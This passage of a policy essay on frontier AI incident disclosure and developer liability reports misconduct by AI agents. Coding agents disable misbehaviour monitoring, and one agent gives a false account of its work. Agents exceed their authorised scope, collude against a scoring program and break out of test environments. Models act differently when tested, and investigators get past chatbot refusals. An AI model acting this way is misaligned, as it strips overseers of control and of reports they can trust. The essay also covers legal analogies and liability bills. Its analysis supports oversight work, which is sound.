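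OpenAI later gave its reasons, saying that the wiki activity wasn't a security incident, that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such things. These reasons have some merit. No American law required a report, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far wouldn't have covered these events. But OpenAI itself decided that the episode wasn't a security incident. An outside expert who read the agents' edits thought that some of them amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. When developers can decide which of their own incidents they must disclose, they will tend to leave out borderline cases.

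OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had the report but wouldn't say when it had arrived. If it arrived before the Reuters story, a legal duty had prompted OpenAI to disclose without public pressure; otherwise, the report is little evidence that the duty works. Rep. Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, said that he and Rep. Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

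There were other delays besides the wiki. On September 16 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI had found three of the cases on May 25, 114 days before publication, a fourth 69 days before and a fifth 38 days before. The earliest of the six events dated from October 2025. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. If the untested claims in California's lawsuit are right, many more of OpenAI's incidents never became public.

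OpenAI's record then improved. Along with the six reports, it announced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme under which staff flag incidents and safety and alignment teams decide which to publish. According to news reports cited in an email among the Australian documents, the deadlines are six business days for cases ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation.

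Two cases in October are an early test of the scheme. On October 3 and 6, coding agents inside OpenAI disabled parts of the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. The company noticed each case the same day and published both on October 20, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). That was 12 business days after the first case and 10 after the second, so OpenAI met the longer deadline if it runs from discovery. When it published, OpenAI admitted that it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to a post quoted in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026).

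In the October 6 case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra reported that it had finished moving some code but didn't mention that the monitoring was gone. When asked about it, the agent gave an answer that OpenAI classed as false. This should worry anyone who relies on a developer's records, because developers increasingly let agents do engineering work and write up the results. If nobody checks those write-ups, a company can pass on an agent's false statement.

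### The evidence in developers' favour

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on September 28. No regulator had ordered this. OpenAI didn't bury the test results, and its decision to give up a flagship launch because of them is better evidence than any statement of principle. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies cited such pauses when they called for stricter rules on November 30.

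Developers also publish unfavourable findings in their safety documents. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. This disclosure, made on launch day, gave critics their best argument against the release. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

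These examples show that developers sometimes report against their own interest, but not that they usually do. Outsiders hear about releases that companies shelve, but have no list of those that went ahead after similar results. Disclosing the finding about Astra's reasoning is stronger evidence of candour than disclosing a high hacking score would be, because no customer wants a model that is harder to monitor.

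The accounts of the Hugging Face attack changed several times, which critics could easily take for evasion. OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later clarified that two other incidents were separate. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changing such claims silently would be the failure, while a dated correction preserves what a company knew at the time. That seems right, because developers will delay their first reports if regulators treat every correction as an admission of lying.

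### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute published test results for GPT-6 Astra on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that testers used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off, in a fully simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

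OpenAI's own findings were consistent with the institute's. On September 1, it had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The institute added a comparison with the previous model and a rate for how often Astra uses its abilities without being told to. Such unprompted use is a different danger from the capability that a "Critical" rating describes, and it calls for different safeguards. The filters were off, so the rate doesn't apply to the version that ordinary customers use.

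METR, a non-profit evaluator, published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers, which is a more specific motive than the simple cheating described in early public accounts. Locking up the answer key wouldn't stop agents that are interested in the scorer. METR reached its own conclusions, but it presumably had to rely on OpenAI's records for its evidence.

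Outside figures can also be unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it produced three incompatible estimates and described them as not robust. A developer could have quoted only the estimate that suited it, without inventing anything. METR instead published the disagreement, which is less convenient for a regulator that wants one number but much more informative.

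In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack. Investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), all four platforms refused some requests or took other protective steps, but investigators got past every platform's protections in less than 12 hours.

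The GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between platforms. Anthropic reasonably asked whether the chatbots had offered anything beyond an ordinary internet search, which the GAO hadn't set out to answer. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), but the GAO did not verify this. The study still shows that investigators can learn something about chatbots without special access or the developer's help by using them as customers do, though this approach works only after release.

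Access before release may be shrinking. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, according to a September 9 report (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). By September 25, there were reports that the institute would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report published in November, lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British law (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). Because developers can decline, existing comparisons may come disproportionately from models whose developers were comfortable with the result.

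Outside testing can itself cause accidents, and more testers means more places where they can happen. In August OpenAI described incidents at the UK institute and at Irregular, a private testing company. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's account of the Irregular case, in which a model broke into a real website from a test environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet.

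### Studies of what developers publish

The broadest measure of how much developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2025 edition rated 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about their models. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition added new questions and assessed some companies for the first time. The index measures whether companies publish information, but not whether that information is true.

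*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 companies' public conduct with the promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but never described how would also have scored zero, so the result probably understates the companies' security, though it seems about right as a measure of what an outsider can confirm.

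*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations published later. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined in some areas, such as bias and environmental effects. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. They can test a released product for the everyday social harms the study covers, but they would find it much harder to make up for what developers leave out about weapons or loss of control.

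There is direct evidence of developers picking the best of many results on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. Nobody has shown that a developer did this with a test for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders noticed it on Chatbot Arena only because a third party ran the site and had records of the private versions. When a developer runs its own safety test, those records stay inside the company.

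The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, claiming that the model lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at high cyber risk. OpenAI replied, as Fortune reported in February, that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The two sides agreed on how OpenAI had classified the model but not on what it had promised, and no court has settled the question.

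### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX under some of the strictest rules of any industry. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, but at first described a system that would act only in unusual high-speed conditions. It later extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that Boeing's documents had presented the system in fragments to different groups of officials, which made it difficult for anyone to see what the whole system did.

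The House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) says that Boeing didn't give the FAA the result of a 2012 simulator test of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the outcome as catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The FAA had delegated much of its work to Boeing employees who were supposed to act on its behalf, and some of them knew about the test.

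A candid account of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, could have cost Boeing a great deal of money. Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and it had agreed to discount each plane sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

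Much of this could happen with a frontier model. A developer can add tools or train the model further after the evaluators have left, and a file can contain every fact without any reader being able to put them together. The FAA's delegation of work to Boeing employees also shows the weakness of examiners whom the company pays. The FAA had the power to refuse approval and decades of experience with aircraft, but it still approved a system it didn't understand.

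After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days. Investigators could study the wreckage and compare their findings with an agreed idea of how an aircraft should respond. A regulator could withdraw a hosted AI model almost as quickly, but not one whose weights are public. Frontier AI review also has no equivalent yet of the four-second assumption, a stated figure that a single bad test could contradict.

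### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software recognised when they were being tested. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation (2015), the software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold almost half a million of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had similar software.

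Official testing missed Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found them in a small study for a non-profit group, published in 2014, by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit.

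Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions had caused the figures, and recalled the cars to update the software. California's regulators tested the cars again, found that they still polluted too much, and rejected the explanation. The company admitted the deception only when officials made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 models. In this case, the power to withhold approval was more useful for getting the company to tell the truth than for keeping polluting cars off the market, since regulators had approved the cars for seven years.

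Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to behave differently in emissions tests and knew what the cars really emitted, so a subpoena or a whistleblower could have exposed them. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and staff accounts in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* describe internal models giving monitors misleading explanations. A developer may therefore honestly report good results that don't hold in use. If a model has picked up such behaviour in training, there may be no incriminating email to find and no employee who knows about it.

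The road test is the part of the Volkswagen case that applies best to AI. The West Virginia researchers found the excess emissions by measuring the cars in ordinary use, with equipment Volkswagen didn't control. A regulator can do something similar by comparing a developer's results with records of what the model does for its users. But the researchers could get the cars without asking Volkswagen, and they could compare their measurements with a legal limit in grams per mile. Nobody can get an unreleased model without going through the developer, and most of the dangers that matter still have no agreed limit.

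## Whether a regulator's position can protect a developer that discloses fully

Unlike Boeing and Volkswagen, which hid facts from their regulators, a developer may disclose everything, including its worst test results. If officials see those results and allow the release, the developer may expect that nobody should later treat it as a wrongdoer. American law supports that expectation only in some cases, depending largely on whom the developer wants protection from and what the officials did.

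A developer may fear four things after disclosing. The regulator may change its mind, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model whose safeguards officials had tried to break before launch. Another authority, such as a state attorney general, may take a harsher view of the same facts. People harmed by the model may sue. And the regulator may penalise the developer for what it reported.

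Officials may respond to a disclosure with silence, or with informal comfort in a meeting or an email. They may send a no-action letter, in which agency staff write that they won't recommend enforcement if the company does what it has described. Or they may formally approve the product under a statute. Unless a statute adds something, American law gives roughly this much protection:

| | If the regulator changes its mind | Against other authorities | Against private lawsuits | Against penalties for what was reported |
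|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | None | Weak evidence of care, at best | None |
| Informal comfort | Very little | None | Some evidence of care | Very little |
| No-action letter | Fairly good while the facts stay the same, but it doesn't bind the agency | None | Some evidence of care | Little, since it usually covers future conduct |
| Formal approval | Good until the agency revokes it by the proper procedure | Depends on the statute | Better evidence of care; a full defence only under some statutes | Covers only what the agency approved |

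The column on private lawsuits reflects the ordinary compliance defence. In most states, a defendant that met the safety regulations may tell the jury so, but the jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more.

### Relying on what officials say

Estoppel stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it, but it rarely works against the US government. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him an out-of-date answer. He relied on it to work extra hours and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him because the government may pay out money only as Congress has authorised, whatever an official has said.

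That reasoning covers payments from the Treasury, and the Court left open whether estoppel could succeed in other kinds of cases. But it observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on an agency contact's statement that a test result was acceptable.

Criminal cases are a little different. In 1973 the Court let a chemical company argue that it shouldn't be convicted of polluting a river because the government's regulations had misled it about whether it needed a permit. So official reassurance might keep a developer's managers from being prosecuted, but it would do much less to keep the model on sale.

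No-action letters are firmer because they are written and specific. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission have sent them for decades. In each letter, the staff repeat the facts the company supplied and warn that different facts could lead to a different answer, so a company that leaves out something important gets little protection. The letter doesn't bind the commissioners, the courts or private plaintiffs.

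Such a letter can quickly go out of date. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave one to Upstart, which used machine learning to decide who should get a loan and agreed to send the bureau data on its lending. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model. The bureau needed time to study the change, so Upstart asked to end the letter rather than wait. Frontier developers change their models and the software around them more often than that. A letter about one version would soon cover nothing that customers use, unless the agency also said which changes the developer didn't need to report.

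A federal agency's assurance does not bind a state. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Gov. Newsom proposing a safe harbour from California's rules for developers who comply with emerging federal and international frameworks, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay that calls the idea regulatory arbitrage. A company has a fair complaint if it must describe the same test to three authorities in three formats. But the federal framework consists mostly of voluntary agreements, so Lehane's proposal could have let developers replace duties that a state can enforce with unenforceable promises.

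### The permit shield in water law

The Clean Water Act ties protection to disclosure. A company needs a permit to discharge pollutants into American rivers, and if it complies with the permit, the law treats it as complying with the Act's main limits. Under this rule, which lawyers call the permit shield, the company does not have to change its methods whenever the regulations change, or defend its permit against claims that the limits are too lax.

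Carroll County, Maryland, ran a sewage plant that released warm water into a trout stream called Piney Run. Its permit limited several pollutants but didn't mention heat, and a conservation group sued. The trial judge imposed $400,000 in penalties. The Fourth Circuit threw out the penalties in *Piney Preservation Assoc v. Comm's of Carroll County* (2001), usually known as *Piney Run*, and set a two-part test for when a permit protects its holder over a pollutant it doesn't list. The holder must have complied with the permit and with the Clean Water Act's disclosure rules, and the discharge must have been within the "reasonable contemplation" of the officials when they issued the permit. The county met the test because it had told the officials about the heat.

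A & G Coal, which had a permit for a surface mine in Virginia, failed the same test in 2014. Environmental groups had found selenium, which can poison aquatic life, in the water from two of its ponds. The company replied that it had disclosed every pollutant it knew of and hadn't known about the selenium. Wilkinson (2014), in *Southern Appalachian Mountain v. A & G Coal Corporation*, rejected this argument for a unanimous court. The federal form requires an applicant to mark each listed pollutant as "Believed Present" or "Believed Absent", and Virginia's instructions also required a laboratory analysis for selenium. A & G had done neither. Wilkinson wrote that a rule excusing this would encourage "willful blindness".

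This is the most useful precedent for frontier AI, because it deals with the case in which a regulator can't tell a company that is hiding bad news from one that never looked. The form requires the company to answer. A similar form for AI models could list the dangerous capabilities and require the developer to state, for each one, whether it had tested for it, how many times, and what it found. A developer that left an answer blank would lose the protection.

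The second part of the test discourages developers from burying dangers in their disclosures. A developer that mentions a danger once in a 2,000-page file would struggle to show that officials had it in mind when they decided. Boeing would have had the same difficulty, because its disclosures about MCAS were scattered.

Under the permit shield, a pollutant can be disclosed and expected yet subject to no limit, which leaves people downstream with little to enforce. But the shield covers only claims under the Clean Water Act, so people can still bring ordinary claims for compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that people harmed by water pollution could still sue under the nuisance law of the state the pollution came from.

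### Defences against people who have been hurt

Some doctrines go further and stop injured people from recovering anything.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

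The Court added the duty to warn because, without it, a contractor might lose the contract by reporting a danger but would lose nothing by hiding it. A frontier developer with a launch date has the same incentive to keep quiet. But the duty covers only what the contractor actually knows, so *Boyle* is more lenient than the coal case toward a company that avoids finding out.

Few AI products would qualify for the defence. A developer that built a model to the Pentagon's detailed specifications might, but one that sends officials a finished chatbot and hears no objection wouldn't, because the government specified nothing. Lower courts have also refused the defence to contractors whose designs officials approved without substantive review.

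Pre-emption is broader, since it can protect ordinary commercial products. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, so it can block injury lawsuits, most of which rest on state law. Two cases about medical products, decided a year apart, reached opposite results.

Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after its balloon catheter burst inside him during a heart procedure. The FDA had approved the catheter, and a 1976 statute bars states from setting requirements for medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against the design would amount to such a requirement, so Riegel's claims failed. He could have won only by showing that Medtronic had broken the federal rules.

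In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let Diana Levine keep an award of several million dollars from a drug manufacturer, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Levine had lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug in a way known to carry that risk. The Court ruled for her because Congress had passed no clause barring such suits over prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without asking the FDA first.

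A hosted AI model looks much more like Levine's drug than Riegel's catheter. The maker of an approved device generally has to go back to the FDA before changing the design, so it can argue that the law kept it from making the change. A developer can add a filter the same day, without waiting for approval. The American AI Security Act would make developers follow the NSA's recommendations, but nothing reported about the bill suggests that it would stop them from doing more. A developer would therefore need Congress to write a clause like the one for devices, and Congress would have to believe that the review justified that protection.

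The depth of review matters in these cases. The Court noted in *Riegel* that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval. Twelve years earlier, the Court had refused similar protection to the maker of a pacemaker that reached the market by an easier route, in which the FDA spent about 20 hours checking only whether the device resembled an older one. Seven people could spend 1,200 hours on an AI model in a 30-day review, but they would lack agreed limits to check it against, which FDA reviewers have for a catheter.

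Under *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), a drug company can defeat a claim that its label needed a stronger warning if it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA replied that it would not approve the change. Silence from the agency isn't enough. Protection from liability seems fairest when a company told officials about a danger, offered to deal with it and was refused, and this rule comes close to requiring that.

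### Who decides that the regulator was deceived

Michigan gave drug companies the strongest protection from liability of any state. Under a 1995 law, a drug couldn't count as defective if the FDA had approved it and it carried the approved label. A company lost this immunity if it had intentionally withheld or misrepresented required information and the FDA would otherwise have refused or withdrawn its approval.

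Offering full protection for full disclosure worked badly, though it is a good bargain in principle. The reason was *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), a Supreme Court case about bone screws. The plaintiffs claimed that a consultant had lied to the FDA to get the screws onto the market. The Court held that they couldn't sue on that ground, because policing fraud against the FDA was the FDA's job. It also feared that companies worried about juries would flood the agency with documents it neither wanted nor needed.

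In 2004 a federal appeals court applied this to Michigan, holding that patients could use the exception for concealment only if the federal government had itself found that the company had deceived the FDA. A company whose deception the FDA never detected would keep its immunity. Another appeals court disagreed two years later, in a case about the diabetes drug Rezulin. The Supreme Court took that case but split four to four, leaving the disagreement unresolved. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023.

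Legal protection for AI developers could fail in the same way. Agencies rarely announce that someone has deceived them, partly because it is embarrassing and partly because by then they are reviewing the next model. If Congress wants concealment to end the protection, the statute has to say that a court may decide whether the developer concealed anything, without waiting for the regulator to do so.

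### Immunity for reporting

American aviation offers a narrower kind of protection, which covers the act of reporting but doesn't change liability for harm. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach instructions and barely missed the same ridge. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines.

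The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA pays for the system but doesn't run it, because few pilots would report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later learns of it from another source. The finding of a violation still goes on the pilot's record. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't use it if the FAA has found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. It doesn't affect passengers' right to sue.

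The FAA has a separate programme for companies. An airline can avoid a civil penalty if it discovers its own breach, tells the FAA before the agency learns of it, stops the breach at once and carries out an approved fix. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have earned protection for its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by writing to the agency promptly, and would have lost some or all of it by waiting 29 days.

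An anonymous reporting system would be harder to build for AI, because removing names works best when many people could have written the report. Hundreds of thousands of Americans fly aircraft, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone who reads the news could tell which one had reported agents getting out of a cyber evaluation. The reduced penalty for early reporting transfers most easily to AI developers. Kaplow and Shavell's analysis supports such a reduction, and ARI's blueprint would forbid penalties for truthful disclosure itself.

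### The Illinois bill

The boldest proposal for AI was SB 3444, which Sen. Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois in February 2026. It would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that a frontier model caused or materially enabled, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

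To be protected, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it up to the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. It would lose the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it had merely been careless.

The conditions required very little. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, with no minimum standard for any of them. The report had to summarize the results. The developer could redact both documents to protect trade secrets or proprietary information. The shield required the developer to follow the protocol only until release, so a developer that stopped monitoring the model the next day would apparently have kept its immunity. Neither condition applied if the developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the model and one it had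 already evaluated.

A developer with a similar protocol had an even easier route to immunity. The bill would have treated it as meeting the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU's code or signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. CAISI's agreements might well have qualified if they let the government publish its findings. The bill required no particular test result, so a developer could have let CAISI test its model, learned that the model was dangerous, released it anyway and still been immune, unless a court found that reckless.

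The threshold was also strange because a developer whose carelessness helped a terrorist injure 99 people would have faced ordinary lawsuits, while one more victim would have made it immune. Supporters of limits on liability usually argue that the largest losses could bankrupt a useful company. That might justify a cap on damages, but not leaving victims of the larger disaster with nothing when victims of the smaller one can recover in full.

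OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses have the technology. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for certain harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter legally when its activities are highly dangerous, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible".

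OpenAI later disavowed the bill, and it never got out of committee. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The state enacted SB 315 instead. According to the Legal Examiner, only the Attorney General can enforce that law, so injured people have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

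### How California's defence shrank

Under the original March 2025 version of SB 813, private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified models. If a model was certified at the time of the harm, its developer would have had a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's main sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers.

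*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that immunity removes a reason to take care and makes injured people bear losses that others caused. It also noted that prospective certifiers would audit their own independence from the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer attorneys, who seldom agree about liability, both opposed the bill.

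By May 2025 the defence had become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The injured person could still win, but only by proving that the developer had been careless despite the certificate. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that in October Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, was planning another version with a different kind of legal protection, along with similar bills in other states.

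The version that Newsom signed in September 2026 has neither the defence nor the presumption. An audit counts only as evidence, so developers have roughly the ordinary compliance defence they had before the bill. Under the text published by GovBuddy, failing to meet one of the law's standards also doesn't by itself make anyone liable.

### The RISE Act and private governance

Sen. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil claims over an AI tool's mistakes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the tool to serve a client. The professional, who knows the client and can check the answer, would remain responsible.

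In exchange, the developer must publish a model card and the specification that sets out how the model should behave, and must tell professionals about known failures and limits. It may withhold trade secrets only if they don't concern safety. It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the model fails. The developer loses the protection if it acts recklessly or commits deliberate misconduct.

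The RISE Act is far better designed than SB 3444 because it imposes a continuing duty to report, has a narrow scope, and leaves someone other than the developer who can be held responsible. But it is almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk, since it covers professionals serving clients, and a person making a nerve agent isn't one. Its rationale is that the user is better placed to catch a mistake, which doesn't apply to users who want the harm.

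Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving developers immunity from lawsuits over what other people do with their models. To qualify, developers could choose to have a private body certify and regularly audit them. A government commission would license these bodies to write safety standards. A developer would lose the immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the government could revoke the licence of a private body that overlooked violations.

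Ball argues that private bodies can hire experts and rewrite standards faster than an agency can, and that courts are a slow and unpredictable way to decide how safe an AI model should be. Both are good points, but developers would pick their own certifiers, and a lenient one would offer the same immunity for less work. To prevent leniency, the threat to revoke a certifier's licence would have to be believable, even though revoking it might leave several of the country's largest companies without protection at once.

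### One report, one attack

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier examples, tests a new chat model 200 times and finds that it gives usable instructions for a poison-gas attack in 4 runs. Alder adds a filter, which cuts the number to 1 in 200. It reports every run to its regulator. The regulator acknowledges the report and raises no objection, and Alder releases the model.

Eight months later a user gets past the filter and seriously injures 120 people in a shopping centre. Their losses come to $400 million. The attacker has no money, so the victims sue Alder, arguing that it should have waited for a better filter. Assume a jury would agree.

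| Rule | Does it protect Alder? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | No; silence is weak evidence that Alder was careful | Alder |
| A permit shield like the Clean Water Act's | Only with a permit, and then from official penalties, not from victims | Alder |
| Government contractor defence | No; officials didn't set the design | Alder |
| Pre-emption as in *Riegel* | Not after silence; probably yes after a full approval, if a statute said so | Alder, or the victims after approval |
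| The drug rule in *Wyeth* | No; Alder could have improved the filter without permission | Alder |
| Michigan's former immunity | Only if the regulator had approved the model | Alder, or the victims after approval |
| Aviation-style reporting | No; it doesn't apply after an accident or affect private claims | Alder |
| SB 3444 | Yes, if Alder met the conditions and wasn't reckless | The victims |
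| SB 813, version of March 2025 | Yes, if the model was certified | The victims |
| SB 813 as enacted | No; an audit is only evidence | Alder |
| RISE Act | No; the user wasn't a professional serving a client | Alder |
| Ball's plan | Yes, if Alder was certified and not grossly negligent | The victims |

Estoppel wouldn't help Alder against the regulator either. Officials who had said nothing in the spring could order the model off the market in the winter, and could fine Alder if it had broken a rule.

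The government does not pay in any of these cases. Federal law generally bars lawsuits over officials' judgement, even poor judgement, unless the officials ignored a binding rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine to sue on the claim that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data. If a statute obliged the regulator to read Alder's report and respond, and the regulator never opened the file, the victims might have a similar claim. Under a voluntary scheme, they would have no binding rule to cite.

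A particularly bad feature of SB 3444 is that its shield would have been most reliable for the developers that tested least. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, and the best proof of what Alder knew is the test that it ran and reported. A rival that never tested for chemical weapons could more easily show that it hadn't been reckless. The bill required developers to describe their testing procedures, but it let each developer decide what to test for.

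### What protection buys, and what it costs

The main argument for protection is that a record of bad test results helps plaintiffs, which discourages developers from keeping one. Suppose Alder had put the chance of such an attack at 5 per cent. If victims would win 30 per cent of the time without the test record and 70 per cent with it, the record raises Alder's expected damages from $6 million to $14 million. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it to test less or write less down. Complete immunity would remove that incentive and might give regulators results they would otherwise never see.

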